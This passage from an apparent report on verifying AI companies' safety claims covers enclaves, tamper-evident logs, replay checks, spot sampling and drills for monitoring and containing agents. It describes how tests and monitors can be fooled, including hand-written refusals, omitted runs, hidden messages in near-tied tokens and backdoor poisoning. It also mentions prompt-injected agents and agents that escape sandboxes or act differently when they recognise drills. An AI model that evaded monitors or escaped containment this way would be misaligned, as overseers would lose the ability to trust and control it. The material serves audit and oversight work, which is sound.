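Apple already uses a related design for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from iPhones. A phone sends requests only to servers whose software measurements appear in a public log.

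Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with a small open model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, rounded to 4 bits per weight to fit into memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, text similarity and toxic chat. The model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly inside the enclave, compared with 52.6% and 48.6% in two ordinary setups. With 500 questions, these differences are probably noise. The unrounded model scored 58.9% on a graphics processor (GPU), and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to its higher precision and a different context size.

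The prototype was very slow, producing 1.84 tokens a second in the enclave compared with 202 on the GPU. A test of 1,000 attempts with 2,000 tokens each would take nearly two weeks in the enclave and under three hours on the GPU. The paper puts the enclave's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but by its own prices, that is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave is about 48 times as expensive as the GPU at the paper's prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens.

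Most of the slowdown comes from running a language model without a GPU, and newer GPUs have their own protected modes. When Cai and colleagues ran a similar model on one of Nvidia's H100 chips, the protected mode reduced throughput by 15% with a single request and by 3% with 64 at once. That small model fit on one chip, but frontier models need many, and in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of support for several GPUs as a limitation. The slowdown is therefore a weak objection for small models, but neither experiment shows whether it is a serious one for frontier models.

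The protocol can round a model inside an enclave and sign a statement that the small version came from the large one. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a company could then test the small version and sell the large one. But the signature only establishes where the small version came from. The two versions differ in accuracy by 7.5 points, so they may not refuse the same requests.

All of this depends on trusting the hardware vendor. In the prototype, Amazon designed the enclave system and owned the machine. It is also a large investor in Anthropic, so a rival developer might want a different company to vouch for the test. Running the test on several vendors' hardware would let readers choose which vendor's signature to trust, but the model and the questions would then be only as secret as the least secure vendor could keep them.

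Attackers with physical access are a more serious worry. According to a conference recap on daily.dev, researchers at Real World Cryptography 2026 presented attacks in which hobbyist equipment, placed between processor and memory, recovered private keys from Intel and AMD systems. Anyone with a key used for hardware attestation could sign a statement about a test that never took place. A cloud customer can reasonably hope that strangers won't get into the data centre, but when an AI company tests its own model on its own servers, the party being examined has physical access to the hardware. IFP, a US think tank, proposes AI chips with a tamper-proof enclosure and an auxiliary processor that could confirm that a model had passed an evaluation without revealing anything more. Until such chips exist, running the test on a neutral party's servers matters about as much as the cryptography.

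The Attestable Audits design also publishes one overall score and no transcripts. This keeps the questions confidential, but an assessor who doubts the scoring has no transcripts to check. The enclave could encrypt the transcripts for the assessor and include their hash in the signed statement, which would be close to the three-step proposal.

### Detecting a substituted model from outside

Without attestation, a customer can only judge which model is running by studying its answers. Most research on this concerns cloud providers that host other companies' open models and could save money by secretly substituting a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues tried several ways of detecting such substitutions.

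Software that recognises a model's writing style works well when the models are very different. Earlier studies reported about 98% accuracy between unrelated models and about 80% between larger and smaller members of one family. Cai and colleagues trained similar classifiers on 10,000 samples from each version of four models to tell originals from 8-bit copies, but accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance. Asking a model to identify itself didn't work either, because models can rarely state their own size or number format correctly, and an instruction such as "You are LLaMA" usually made other models give a false name.

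A statistical test did somewhat better. It compares many answers from the service with answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model, and checks whether they differ by more than chance would explain. For larger models, it could detect a provider that replaced every answer. When the provider replaced only 20% of them, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest provider. Differences in serving software can also cause false alarms.

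The most sensitive evidence was the probability the model assigns to each token. But providers can withhold these probabilities, and in March 2025 four of the eleven that Cai and colleagues surveyed revealed none.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for partial substitution, where a provider uses a different model for only some of its answers. It measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. An honest provider's unusual settings can shift the scores of all the answers, so the method first corrects for any shared shift. It then counts the answers that are still unusually surprising and raises an alarm if there are more than legitimate settings would produce. TokenRhythm reports that the method detects low rates of substitution with few queries and outperforms adapted versions of earlier tests. These results come from the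 developer's own evaluation, and a provider that knew the method might find ways around it.

These methods help less with a frontier company's private model, because they need a trusted copy for comparison and outsiders don't have one. An assessor could save a large set of the model's answers on the day of the official test and compare the service's answers with them each month. She would notice a crude replacement of the model, but she would probably miss a looser filter that affects one request in 10,000.

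### What a transcript must hold

Knowing which system ran is only half of the evidence, and the other half is what it did. A transcript that is good enough for reconstruction needs:

- the hashes of the snapshot and harness, the run number, the random seed, and the start and finish times;
- everything the model received, including the system prompt and the full reply from every tool;
- everything it produced, including its written reasoning and any drafts that a filter blocked;
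- each safeguard's decision, and any action by a human;
- errors, timeouts and retries;
- the final state of the test environment, and the grader's version and verdict.

A log needs to include tool replies, even though they are long. In the case of the deleted invoices from section one, a log without the email's text would show the deletion but not the hidden instruction that led to it.

During long tasks, many agents summarise their earlier work when they run short of space in the context window, and from then on the model receives the summary in place of that work. The transcript should therefore record the input the model received at each step. Otherwise an investigator might blame the model for ignoring a warning that the summary had left out.

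Retries matter because a harness can hide safety failures by accident. If it restarts any attempt that takes over ten minutes, and writing working ransomware takes twelve, every attempt that would have succeeded is counted as a timeout.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A company that holds its own transcripts can edit them. In a hash chain, each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so later entries depend on earlier ones. The hashes in this example are invented and shortened to four characters:

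| Entry | Record | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run 1: refused | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Run 2: wrote ransomware | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | Run 3: refused | a94b | 30f2 |

Suppose an employee changes entry two to "refused". Its hash also changes, say to 5d08, but entry three still contains the old hash, a94b, so the two no longer match. The employee can correct this by putting 5d08 into entry three, but that changes entry three's hash from 30f2, so entry four needs updating too. In a chain of a million entries, she would have to update every entry after the edit.

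A computer can do that in seconds, so the chain is no protection if the company holds the only copy. Lehtinen points out in a discussion on a web-standards mailing list that anyone can generate a hash, whereas a signature requires a secret and so ties an entry to someone. But a company can still sign a rewritten chain, so somebody outside the company has to hold a copy of the latest hash. If an assessor received 30f2 on the day of the test, no rewritten version of these three entries will match it.

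To check one entry against the latest hash, the assessor has to follow the chain from that entry to the end. A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. With four transcripts, for example, the company hashes each one, hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together, then hashes those two results into a single root, which it gives to the assessor. To prove later that transcript three was among them, the company supplies that transcript, the hash of transcript four, and the combined hash of one and two. The assessor recomputes the root from these and compares it with the original.

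Each extra level of the hash tree doubles the number of transcripts it can hold and adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty levels hold 2^20 transcripts, or just over a million, so proving that one transcript belongs to the set takes about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, that is about 640 bytes. A company can therefore give a court one transcript and prove that it was in the original set without disclosing the others. Web browsers have for years relied on public logs built this way to expose fraudulent website certificates.

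### Runs that never reached the log

Hash chains and Merkle trees protect only the records put into them, so a company can leave out its worst runs and still have an intact log.

A company can make a test result look much better by running several batches and reporting only the best one, even if every transcript in that batch is genuine. Suppose a model helps with ransomware in 4 of every 1,000 attempts on average. A single batch of 1,000 attempts has about a 9% chance of containing at most one success. If the company runs five batches, the chance that at least one of them has at most one success rises to about 38%.

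Numbering the runs helps if the harness assigns each number and sends it to someone outside the company before the run begins. The company must then explain any gap, such as a jump from 411 to 413. It can also commit to the whole plan in advance by writing down the snapshot, prompts, number of attempts and scoring rule, and giving an assessor the hash of that document before testing. The company can keep the plan secret until afterwards, but it can't change it undetected. If the plan lists 1,000 runs, the company must have a record of each one.

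Some runs will be missing for innocent reasons, such as server crashes. A fair rule is to count every missing run as a failure when calculating the worst case. With 4 recorded failures and 5 missing runs, the worst case is 9 failures in 1,000 runs, which is still below the company's 1% threshold. With 15 missing runs, it is 19 in 1,000, which is above the threshold, so the company needs either the missing records or a new test.

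A company could still run tests in private and commit to its plan only after finding prompts on which the system happened to do well. To prevent this, it should first hand over the snapshot's hash and then let the assessor choose the prompts and random seeds. Enclaves alone don't solve the problem, because those in Attestable Audits start with empty memory and keep no count of earlier tests. They publish a signed statement when they start, before anyone uploads a model, so a start with no score after it should prompt questions. But a test on a machine outside the scheme would not appear in the log, so assessors would need other evidence, such as records of computer use or an employee's account.

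### Logging duties in the EU

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks. The system's provider and the organisation using it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law requires something different. Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. This includes test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, so the attestation comes from a person rather than from hardware.

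These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Developers of general-purpose models have been under different rules since 2 August 2025. They must document how they tested a model and what they found. Developers of the most capable models must also document adversarial testing and keep track of serious incidents. The rules don't require developers to keep every transcript. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

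Article 12 also doesn't require hash chains, outside copies or any other specific protection against editing. A firm could meet the six-month retention minimum with an ordinary database that its own administrators can alter. Six months is too short if a hiring system's bias goes unnoticed for a year.

### The costs of keeping everything

Storage is rarely an obstacle. The text of a thousand attempts of 20,000 tokens each takes up roughly 80 megabytes. Storing the model's probability for every possible token at every step would take about eight terabytes, but few investigations need those probabilities.

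Privacy is a bigger problem. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the obligation to keep saving new conversations ended that September. The order would have helped anyone investigating what ChatGPT had said, but it reduced the privacy of people who had good reason to think their conversations were gone.

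Large logs are also worth stealing. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was open to the internet. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. A leak of safety-test transcripts could be worse, since they would include the successful attacks.

A company can delete a sensitive record and keep its hash, which leaves the chain intact and shows that something was there. But if the record is a ten-digit phone number, it has only ten billion possible values, and a good graphics card can hash them all in seconds to find the match. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to the record before hashing it, then deleting that value along with the record. Once both are deleted, nobody can recover what the record said, even if an investigator later needs it.

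Companies can avoid much of this conflict by keeping test records longer than customer records. Transcripts of paid testers attacking a model contain little private information, so a company can encrypt them and keep them for ten years. Customers' conversations justify a much shorter period, except for those connected to a known incident.

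## Re-running a test to check its result

Suppose the company with the ransomware test has kept its snapshot, its harness and all 1,000 transcripts. An assessor loads the snapshot, sends the first request again with the same settings, and gets a different answer. That alone doesn't show that the company did anything wrong, because language models often answer identical requests differently, even with random sampling switched off.

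### Why identical requests get different answers

At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The serving software normally picks a token at random, favouring high scores, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the highest score, so the same request should produce the same text.

Re-running a test often doesn't give the same result, because computers round numbers. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A model adds up thousands of numbers for each token, so a different order of addition gives slightly different logits. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which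 one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that the order of additions in a language model changes with the server's load. A server handles requests in batches, and its kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic) split their sums differently for large and small batches. The same request can therefore get different answers depending on how many other requests the server is handling. Many engineers had believed that the order varied because a GPU does many calculations at once and they finish unpredictably. But a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets the same result each time.

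The lab asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical until the 103rd token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and the other 8 with "New York City".

The lab then wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. But the new kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement to one kernel.

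Rounding can also change test scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size or the number or type of GPUs can alter responses enough to affect accuracy. The problem is worst for reasoning models, where a small difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

### Deterministic serving in 2026

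Companies no longer have to build deterministic serving themselves. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for the open-source serving program SGLang. The mode is based on the Thinking Machines work. *LLM-42* (2026) offers determinism only for the requests that need it, such as evaluations and audits. Its software generates tokens quickly, checks them using a fixed order of addition, and goes back if the results differ.

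Matching results across different hardware is harder. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports bit-for-bit agreement across three generations of Nvidia GPUs, but only for a model's linear layers, not the whole computation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a method that leaves the server at full speed and later repeats its additions in the same order, emulating one Nvidia GPU on another if necessary. The checker needs enough information about how the server ran the request, and the method fails if the server uses operations whose order is truly unpredictable.

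Cankaya also explains that an exact match is worth the effort because a dishonest provider can hide things within any allowance for rounding differences. For example, the provider could encode secret messages in the choice between nearly tied tokens.

The slowdown hardly matters for a company's official tests. Taking 60% longer over 1,000 attempts costs little compared with paying the specialists who wrote the tests. But if the company tests in deterministic mode and serves customers in the faster mode, the system it tests runs on different serving software from the one it sells. The difference is probably harmless, and the company can check this by running the same requests in both modes.

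### Checking a computation without an exact match

An assessor whose hardware differs from the provider's needs a way to tell rounding differences from cheating. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this by comparing activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to its logits. As the model writes, the provider saves a compressed record of the 128 largest activations in its last layer once every 32 tokens, using the largest because rounding disturbs them least. The assessor later runs the finished text through their own copy of the model and compares its activations with the record.

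She can process the whole text in one pass, whereas the provider had to generate it token by token. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a training run that used TOPLOC, reports that the check is up to 100 times faster than the original generation.

The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, which is roughly their order of magnitude. When Ong and colleagues varied the GPUs and software but ran the model honestly, at most 28 values differed. When they secretly told the model to praise tacos in every response, at least 67 values differed.

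TOPLOC has a weakness that matters greatly for safety tests. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that matching activations show that the model processed a text, but not that the model wrote it. A company could write 1,000 polite refusals by hand, run them through the real model and pass every check.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, also checks the random choices. The serving software adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider discloses the seed that generated these numbers, the verifier can produce the same ones and work out which token she would have picked. She then calculates a gap for each token:

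gap = (*ℓᵥ* + *T* × *gᵥ*) − (*ℓ꜀* + *T* × *g꜀*)

Here *v* is the verifier's token, *c* is the one the provider claims, *ℓ* is a logit, *g* is a random number and *T* is the temperature. The gap is zero when the two tokens agree, which happens for over 98% of tokens in honest runs. It is small if rounding decided a near tie, and usually large if the text came from another source. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from runs she trusts. Handwritten refusals would fail this comparison because the model would have produced different words with the same random numbers.

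Karvonen and colleagues also tested Activation-DiFR, which compares activations as TOPLOC does but compresses them differently.

| Method | Provider keeps | Verifier recomputes | Reported accuracy | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | The largest activations | No errors in its designers' tests of changed models, prompts and precision | Text from another source; slight retraining |
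| Token-DiFR | The text and the random seed | Each choice of token | Near-perfect detection of 4-bit copies within 300 tokens | Very small changes, if the hardware differs |
| Activation-DiFR | A short fingerprint of the activations | The same fingerprint | Near-perfect detection of 4-bit copies from 2 tokens | Text from another source |

These results come from models of 70 billion parameters or fewer, and the designers chose which kinds of cheating to test. Subtler changes also take more evidence to detect. Token-DiFR needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that a provider had rounded the model's short-term memory to 8 bits. With one model on mixed hardware, the standard version couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0, although it could when the provider and verifier used the same setup.

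All three methods require the model's weights, so for a private model the verifier must be the company or an assessor with access. Companies have their own reasons to run such checks, such as finding bugs. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the most likely tokens from being chosen, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

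### Zero-knowledge proofs and their cost

A zero-knowledge proof would let outsiders check a private model without seeing its weights. The company first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, much as a hash would. After the model answers a request, the company's software expresses the computation as a huge set of equations and produces a short proof that the equations hold for the committed weights. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything else.

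The obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. Karvonen and colleagues cite 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model using one system, and 803 seconds per pass for a 13-billion-parameter model using another, zkLLM. (Ong and colleagues describe the 803 seconds as the time to check a proof, but zkLLM's designers say they can produce one in under 15 minutes, which fits Karvonen and colleagues' reading.) At 803 seconds per token, a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days to prove, and the whole test of 1,000 attempts would take about 51 years on one machine. These estimates are probably too high, since a prover could cover a finished text in one large pass, as TOPLOC's verifier does, but they give an idea of how far the method is from practical use.

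Those figures date from 2024 and 2025, and the overhead has been falling. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting that the research group FAR.AI co-hosted, reports that proofs have historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model, but that recent progress makes real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years. It gives no current figure for the overhead, so a company that promises such proofs today should have to demonstrate one on a frontier-size model.

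Proof systems also have to allow for rounding differences, because they don't reproduce a GPU's arithmetic exactly. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes generating proofs only for the answers an auditor selects. Each proof would show that the logits were close to those of the full-precision model, not that they matched exactly.

### Spot checks

Whichever method an assessor uses, she rarely needs to apply it to every record. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and she checks *k* at random, the chance that she finds at least one false record is:

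1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 1% of the records are altered, each check has a 99% chance of missing the alterations. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so she catches the company about 95% of the time. Those 300 checks work about as well on a million records as on ten thousand.

Checking only a sample of records can miss tampering, because a company may need to alter very few of them. Suppose the model helped with ransomware 8 times in 1,000. Rewriting 4 of those transcripts as refusals would halve the published failure rate while changing only 0.4% of the records. An assessor who checked 300 different transcripts would find at least one of the altered ones about 76% of the time. To reach 95%, she would have to check more than half of the transcripts, so for a test of this size she might as well check all 1,000.

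The company must also commit to its records before it learns which ones the assessor will check. Otherwise, it could make only those records accurate. In the INTELLECT-2 run, computers outside the organisers' control generated text for training, and validators checked a random sample. Operators lost their rewards if a check failed, and because they couldn't predict which outputs would be checked, they had reason to be honest throughout.

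Checks can also raise false alarms. If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest records, then 300 checks on an entirely honest company have a 95% chance of raising at least one alarm, the same as the chance of catching the cheat in the first example. A single alarm is therefore a reason to repeat the check, preferably on the same type of hardware and with more tokens, before accusing the company.

### Spot checks of training runs

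Some safety claims are about how a company made its model, for example that it left certain biology papers out of the training data. Training adjusts the model's weights in many steps, each using a small batch of data. A checker can load a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training), repeat the next steps with the recorded data, and compare the results with those of the original run. The checkpoint needs to include the optimiser's running averages, the random seed and the position in the data as well as the weights, because the next step depends on all of them.

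In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) built a way to check fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts an existing model, by repeating some of its steps. The provider seals its records before the auditor chooses which steps to repeat. In a run of 200 steps, an auditor who checks 10 at random has a 5% chance of picking a bad step if only one is bad, and a 41% chance of picking at least one if ten are bad.

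Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by concentrating checks on steps with unusual statistics. This method detected altered learning rates well and cut audit time by 49% in one setting and 67% in another. It was much worse at detecting steps the provider had skipped, where the audit took 38% longer than one with purely random checks. The provider reports these statistics itself, so one that cheated carefully would keep them looking ordinary.

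Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) went further in *OPEN-1B*, training a small language model from scratch so that anyone can repeat any training step bit for bit on several kinds of processor. They work for Gensyn, which published the data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and the checking software. By their own measurements, training this way cost about five times as much as ordinary optimised training. Partly for that reason, they used about a tenth as much text as was used for a comparable open model, and their model does worse on benchmarks.

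They wanted every step to be checkable because a few poisoned examples can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. If 5 steps in 100,000 contain such examples, 300 random checks have only a 1.5% chance of hitting one. Gensyn hopes that many independent volunteers will together check every step. Even a complete check would only establish that the company used the data it declared. If the declared data contained the poisoned examples, every step would still replay correctly.

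Open-1B has 1.6 billion parameters, and the largest models in Xia and colleagues' replays had 14 billion, so we can't infer much from either project about the resources needed to check a frontier training run. Someone would also have to provide a place to run the check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider having one country re-run parts of another's declared work in a data centre that both trust not to leak secrets. They call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". An assessor checking a single company's work would have the same problem on a smaller scale.

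### Comparing two failure rates

Statistical replay checks whether the company's failure rate would hold up in a new test. The methods so far don't show this, because they only check whether the company's records are genuine.

The company reported 4 successful requests for ransomware in 1,000. An assessor makes 1,000 fresh attempts and gets 9. She can compare the two rates with a standard statistic:

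*z* = (*p₂* − *p₁*) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n₁* + 1/*n₂*)]

The numerator is the difference between the two rates, 0.009 − 0.004. The denominator is roughly how much that difference would vary by luck if nothing had changed. In it, *p* is the rate in both tests combined (13 in 2,000), and *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of attempts. The result is about 1.4. Luck alone produces a difference at least this large about one time in six, so the two results are compatible.

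If she had found 20 successes, *z* would be about 3.3. A difference that large occurs by chance about once in a thousand times, so the two results would not be compatible. Twenty is also more than the 18 successes that the company said in advance would refute its claim. The evidence would be much weaker, however, if all 20 successes came from two requests, each worded in ten ways. Even with a convincing difference, the cause would remain unknown. It might be a changed filter, more skilful testers or an inaccurate original report.

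A re-run can be compatible with the original result without confirming the claim based on it. Under the more lenient of section two's conventions, the company's 4 successes gave an upper limit of 0.91%, just below its 1% threshold. The assessor's 9 successes don't contradict that result, but combining the tests gives 13 successes in 2,000. The same calculation then gives an upper limit of about 1.03%, so the combined results no longer support the company's claim.

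A rerun of this size would also miss fairly large changes. With 4 successes in the first test, she needs at least 12 in the second for *z* to exceed 1.96, the usual cutoff. If a weakened filter had doubled the true rate from 0.4% to 0.8%, she would get 12 or more only about 11% of the time. To detect a doubling four times out of five, she would need nearly 6,000 attempts in each test.

### Why agents are harder to replay

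A chatbot's answer depends only on the model and the conversation, but an agent's behaviour also depends on the websites and other systems it interacts with. Suppose a company tests whether its shopping agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in web pages. The agent visits five online shops, one of which has a hidden line asking for the customer's address. A month later, one shop has redesigned its site, another has sold out, and a third blocks the agent for visiting too often. The date has also changed, which affects any task with a deadline. To repeat the test, a checker would need a snapshot of the shops as they were and, if the agent negotiates with another company's agent, a snapshot of that agent too.

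Recording every tool's replies solves part of this. When the agent opens a page during the rerun, the harness returns the saved copy, so the model receives exactly the same input as before. The checker can then test each of the model's outputs with exact replay or Token-DiFR.

But a recording contains replies only to what the agent did the first time. If the agent opens a sixth shop on the rerun, the harness has nothing to return. Even a small chance of deviating at each step makes a deviation likely over a long task. An agent with a 98% chance of repeating its recorded action at each step has only a 45% chance of completing 40 steps without deviating. A recording also can't restore effects on the outside world. A saved reply of "message sent" doesn't show whether anyone received the message.

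A useful compromise is to replay the recording up to a critical moment and then let the model choose freely. The checker could restore the agent's context just after it has read the hidden instruction, let it take its next action 500 times, and count how often it gives away the address. This measures the risk at that moment, but not how often agents would reach it. To measure the rate over a whole task, the checker needs a working copy of the environment, with local versions of the shops and a clock she controls. The copy is less realistic than the live web, so she has to argue that the difference doesn't affect the result.

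### Replaying the harness too

Even in a fixed environment, the result depends on the harness as well as the model. For example, a model might solve 60% of a set of puzzle games with a basic harness and 95% with one that manages what the model keeps in its context.

A checker who had the right model and games, but not the second harness, could get 60% and conclude that somebody had inflated the 95%, even though both scores would be genuine. The basic harness would be fairer for comparing models from different companies, as long as every model used it.

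For many safety claims, the higher score matters more. Suppose a company claims that its model is too weak to carry out a cyberattack, based on a low score with a basic harness. An attacker could build a better harness. Repeating the original test would confirm the low score but wouldn't show how much more the model could do. The assessor should therefore also test the model with the best harness she can find or build.

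### Faithful replays of faulty tests

An accurate rerun reproduces a test's mistakes. Suppose the machine that runs the model's ransomware lacks a common software library. Working ransomware that needs the library crashes, and the harness records a failed attempt. As a result, the company reports 4 successes when the true number is 30. Exact replay would reproduce the 4, Token-DiFR would confirm that the transcripts are genuine, and a zero-knowledge proof would tie each transcript to the committed weights. A fresh run of 1,000 attempts on the same machine would also produce about 4 recorded successes.

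To find such a fault, an assessor has to deliberately change the original test. She can first repeat it as exactly as possible, to confirm that she has the same system and procedure, and then change one part at a time. In this case, she could expose the error by running the saved code on an ordinary office computer, without running the model.

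## Checking claims about resilience and containment

Section one described a promise to catch any agent that leaves its sandbox and shut it down within ten minutes. Rerunning a company's usual tests can't check a resilience claim like this. If no agent leaves its sandbox in 10,000 runs, nobody learns whether the monitors work or whether the person on call answers the phone.

### Measuring detection, containment and recovery

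Others can check a company's claim that it can contain and recover from failures if the company reports five measurements: the share of failures it detects, the time to detect them, the time to contain them, the time to restore safe operation, and the damage done in the meantime.

Suppose the company stages 20 harmless escapes. Its monitors flag 15 of them after a median of 12 minutes, and nobody notices the other five. The company could truthfully advertise a median detection time of 12 minutes, because the median leaves out escapes that nobody detected. The share detected is 75%, and with only 20 trials the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%. This test can't show how long the company takes to detect 90% of escapes, because it detected only 75% of them.

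A company can also make its reported times shorter by choosing when the clock starts and stops. Detection looks faster if the clock starts when a monitor first flags something rather than when the agent leaves the sandbox. Containment looks faster if the clock stops when the model stops producing output, even though a program it launched may still be running on someone else's server. A restored service may still have the same weakness. Damage needs a separate measure, such as the number of systems entered or records copied, because software can do a lot of damage in ten minutes.

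The company should report false alarms too, because a monitor that flags every run will detect every escape. At 10,000 runs a day, even a 1% false-alarm rate gives staff about 100 false alarms a day to investigate, and they will probably start clearing alarms without much thought.

### Drills and deliberate faults

Serious failures are rare, so engineers cause small ones on purpose, a practice called fault injection. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, for example, randomly shuts down the company's own servers during working hours, when engineers are around to see whether the service keeps running.

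An AI company could switch off a monitor and see whether agents keep running unwatched. It could make the person on call unreachable and measure how long the alert takes to reach someone else. To test detection, it could plant a transcript in which an agent copies passwords, or tell an agent to try to contact a harmless server outside the sandbox. Testing each part separately shows where a fault lies, but the company also needs drills that run from a simulated escape to the shutdown, because delays often happen when one team hands a problem to another.

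A drill is much more informative if the people it tests don't know about it and somebody else scores it. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had smuggled mock weapons and explosives past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The investigators worked for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, not for the agency that employed the screeners. The screeners would very likely have done better if they had known about the drill and their own managers had scored it.

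Realistic tests of a monitor are hard to design. Engineers who build a monitor tend to test it with the violations they designed it to catch, so it does well. Someone else should design the test violations and include some that resemble no earlier incident. An agent that recognises a staged escape may also behave differently in a real one.

### How banks test their recovery

Since March 2022, UK financial regulators have required banks and insurers to identify their important business services, such as payments, and set an impact tolerance for each. The tolerance is the most disruption the firm could accept before customers or the financial system suffer intolerable harm, and it must include a time limit. Firms had until March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios.

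A bank might decide, for instance, that customers must never go more than 24 hours without being able to make payments. It has to assume that its systems will fail, and base the limit on the harm an outage would cause, not on how fast its engineers think they can fix things. The board approves a written self-assessment, which regulators can demand. But the bank sets its own limit, and a generous one is easy to meet. Customers don't normally see the self-assessment.

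The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires some financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least once every three years. Financial authorities choose the firms. An outside provider studies who might attack the firm and how, and a red team then imitates those attackers on the firm's live systems for at least twelve weeks. A small control team knows about the test, but the defenders do not. Afterwards, the red team and the defenders retrace the attack step by step to see what the defenders missed.

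Under DORA, the largest banks must use outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff but must bring in an outside team for every third test. At the end, the authority signs an attestation that the test met the requirements. People make this attestation, and it covers how the test was run, not how well the defenders did. The detailed results are confidential, which protects the bank but makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the tests reduce harm.

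An AI company could copy much of this. Its impact tolerance might be that no agent has unauthorised internet access for more than ten minutes and that no outside organisation loses data. An outside red team could then stage escapes over twelve weeks without telling the staff who respond to alerts. This carries a risk that a bank's test does not, because a human red team stops when told to, while a capable model that is trying to escape may succeed. Scripted attacks and weaker models are safer but less realistic.

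### OpenAI's monitoring targets

In August 2026 OpenAI said it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring flags a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. If the concern looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

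These targets are much better than "constant oversight", but they only cover the time after monitoring surfaces a concern. OpenAI could meet both targets even if the classifiers overlooked an agent for a week. It also gave no target for the share of violations it detects, and 30 minutes is an aim, for which OpenAI didn't state what percentage of alerts must meet it.

To confirm the targets, an outsider would need several records:

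| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Did monitoring cover every run? | The cluster's own list of jobs, to compare with the monitor's list |
| How fast were the alerts? | The times of the agent's action, the first flag and the alert |
| Did staff pause in time? | The times when someone opened the alert, made a decision and stopped the model |
| Were the cleared alerts really false? | The transcript and a written reason for each one |
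| What did the monitors miss? | Results of planted violations, and a sample of transcripts with no flag |
| Is the 20% accurate? | Computing accounts for the models and for the monitors |

The computing accounts are a useful cross-check because they normally come from a different part of the company. If the monitors used only 5% extra computing in some month, either they had become more efficient or they weren't watching everything. The sample of unflagged transcripts can easily miss rare escapes. If one run in 10,000 contains an escape that the monitors missed, an assessor who reads 300 transcripts at random has only a 3% chance of finding one, so planted violations are a more important test.

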